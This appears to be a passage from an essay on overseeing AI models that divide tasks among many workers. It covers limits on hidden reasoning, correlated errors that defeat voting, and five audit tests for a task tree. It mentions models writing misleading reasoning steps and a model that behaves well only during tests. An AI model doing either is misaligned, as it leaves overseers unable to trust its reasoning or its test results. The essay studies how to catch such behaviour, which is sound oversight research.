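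Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on how much hidden reasoning the designs of Google's Gemma 3 models allow. The models may do less. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a version of this limit that developers can calculate before training, from the model's design and their plans for training and using it. It could warn them that a new design allows much more hidden reasoning. But a limit calculated before training can't show whether the model later learns to write misleading steps.

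Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured what models can do in practice. Their problem resembles a metro map on which several lines of equal length leave a central station. The model receives a list of the connections and the name of one terminus, and has to name the first stop from the centre towards it. The connections near the centre don't reveal the answer, so the model has to follow the whole line.

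Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 did better than chance on lines of up to seven stops. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could learn from training on lines of up to five stops, and the best trained model then managed up to eight. Models trained to write out the steps solved lines of 20 stops after only 20 training updates. The limit without written steps may depend on the training, though. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small models that practised on a mixture of easy and hard problems learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead without writing.

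These limits are more reassuring about hidden plans than about hidden intuitions. Recognizing a voice or an odd clause probably takes many small comparisons made in parallel, much as a BagNet adds up evidence from patches of a photograph, and a model can make many such comparisons in few sequential steps.

The written record may also become sparser as models improve. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra works out elementary steps internally and writes down only the crucial ones. The evidence is indirect, because OpenAI doesn't show users the model's raw reasoning. If the finding is right, an overseer can't assume that each line in the record stands for one small step.

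### Why voting may not help

An overseer who can't look inside a step may want to ask several workers and take a vote. Suppose three workers each have an independent 10% chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong. The majority is wrong if all three err or if exactly two do, which has a probability of

0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.028.

The vote reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. But if the workers are identical copies that make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time. In a case between these two, every worker might get the same 8% of questions wrong, and each might make independent mistakes on another 2%. A vote of three is then wrong about 8.1% of the time, and even a thousand workers couldn't get below 8%.

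Meyerson and colleagues point out that voting worked in the million-step Towers of Hanoi run because the steps were small enough that no wrong answer was more likely than the right one. When a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding votes increases its chance of winning.

Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Switching to more accurate models may therefore make the remaining mistakes more alike. On one set of questions, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although nobody has publicly reported a direct connection between the two.

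A simple vote also counts weak models as heavily as strong ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), the accuracy of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. If one worker answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, two others answer 60% correctly, and all three make independent mistakes, their majority is right only about 79% of the time. An overseer who knows which worker is best would do better to rely on that one alone.

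Averaging can't remove shared errors either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If n forecasts have errors of the same typical size with correlation ρ, averaging them leaves

(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

of the error variance. For three models with ρ = 0.77, that is about 85%, so the typical error shrinks by only 8%. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, and with ρ = 0.2 the error would shrink by 32%. The comparison is rough because the people answered different questions, and even excellent forecasters share an error when something unlikely happens.

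An overseer can measure shared errors before relying on a vote. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does this by having two models answer each question several times and pairing every answer from one with every answer from the other. Suppose the right answer is A. One model replies B, B, B, A and A, and the other replies B, B, C, C and A. Of the 25 pairs, 23 contain at least one wrong answer, and in six of those both models chose B, so the score is 6/23, or 26%. The study also compares each pair of models' score with what other models' answers would predict, since almost all models tend to give some of the same wrong answers.

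### Five tests for a tree

An overseer can also audit the tree itself by changing one thing at a time and rerunning everything that depends on it. For example, an overseer could audit the footbridge tree this way.

1. Alter a subanswer. Change the rust report from "light" to "deep" and see whether the advice changes. If it doesn't, the worker at the top may be ignoring the report. But the bridge might have had to close anyway because of its foundations, so it is worth altering two reports together as well. A capable model might also reject the altered report because it contradicts the others, which is a useful check, not neglect. If the advice does change, the report mattered, but it may still have been wrong.

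2. Withhold the evidence. Take away the photographs and leave only the bridge's name and age. A worker that still reports light rust is either guessing from the age or using something it learned about this bridge in training. A worker that now replies "can't tell" did need the photographs, but it may have been relying on the wrong thing in them, such as the weather.

3. Swap in a weaker model at one position. If the results stay the same, the step probably needs little hidden skill, as the keyword rule showed for detecting placebos. If they get much worse, that step deserves more testing. However, the weaker model may simply have misread its instructions, and on easy cases any step can look simple.

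4. Compare two decompositions. One tree could divide the bridge into its parts, and another could consider floods, rust and overloading in turn. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence because the same model does the work in both. Suppose each tree is wrong about 10% of bridges. If their errors were independent, they would disagree about 18% of bridges. If they disagree about only 4%, they are wrong together about 8%, and one in 12 of the verdicts they agree on is wrong.

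5. Score single steps against known outcomes. Compare the rust reports with what engineers found when they later took the cables apart. An overseer can also give the tree the correct result of one step and see how much its final answers improve. When Reppert and colleagues did this for questions about how well patients had stuck to a treatment, supplying the right passages raised accuracy from 53% to 77%. Choosing passages therefore accounted for about half of the errors.

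Scoring each step separately can miss mistakes in how the tree combines the steps. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that a model got the full question wrong about 40% of the time even when it had answered every subquestion correctly. Testing can also miss rare errors, since a worker that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 300 test cases in a row right.

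If a worker cites sources, someone can look them up. Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal norms that models cited were correct, though the models had no access to legal texts during the test.

Even together, the five tests can miss the one false step in an obfuscated argument. A model that behaved well only during tests would pass all five. Reppert and colleagues call such behavior an extreme danger of training on outcomes, but dividing a task among copies of that model wouldn't remove the danger.

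### When an unexplained step is acceptable

An overseer may not need to understand every step. A hatchery can employ chick sexers who can't explain their skill, because their mistakes become obvious once the birds grow up, which happens soon, and one male among the hens does little harm. Much the same is true of a worker that decides whether a paragraph mentions a placebo. Someone can test it on thousands of paragraphs, and a single mistake rarely matters. A tree of such workers is also easier to audit than one large model that gives only a final answer, because an overseer can find out which steps the answer depends on.

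This reply is strongest when the test cases resemble the real ones and the workers' mistakes are independent. Suppose 1,000 workers each estimate the strength of one joint in a large bridge, all the joints are about equally strong, and each estimate is typically off by 5%. If the errors are random, the average is typically off by only about 0.16%. But if every copy of the model overestimates by 5%, so does the average. Although each estimate has low stakes, the shared error could lead the town to keep a dangerous bridge open.

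The stakes are never low for the worker at the top, because its mistakes go straight into the advice. An overseer can therefore confine unexplained skill to small steps near the bottom of the tree and use a written rule or formula to combine the reports from those steps. The rust worker could use an intuition that nobody can explain, while people could still inspect the town's rule for closing a bridge. A novel or a research plan may need an overall judgment at the top that nobody can turn into a rule. The overseer then has to rely on how the top worker's earlier verdicts turned out, if anyone has kept a record.
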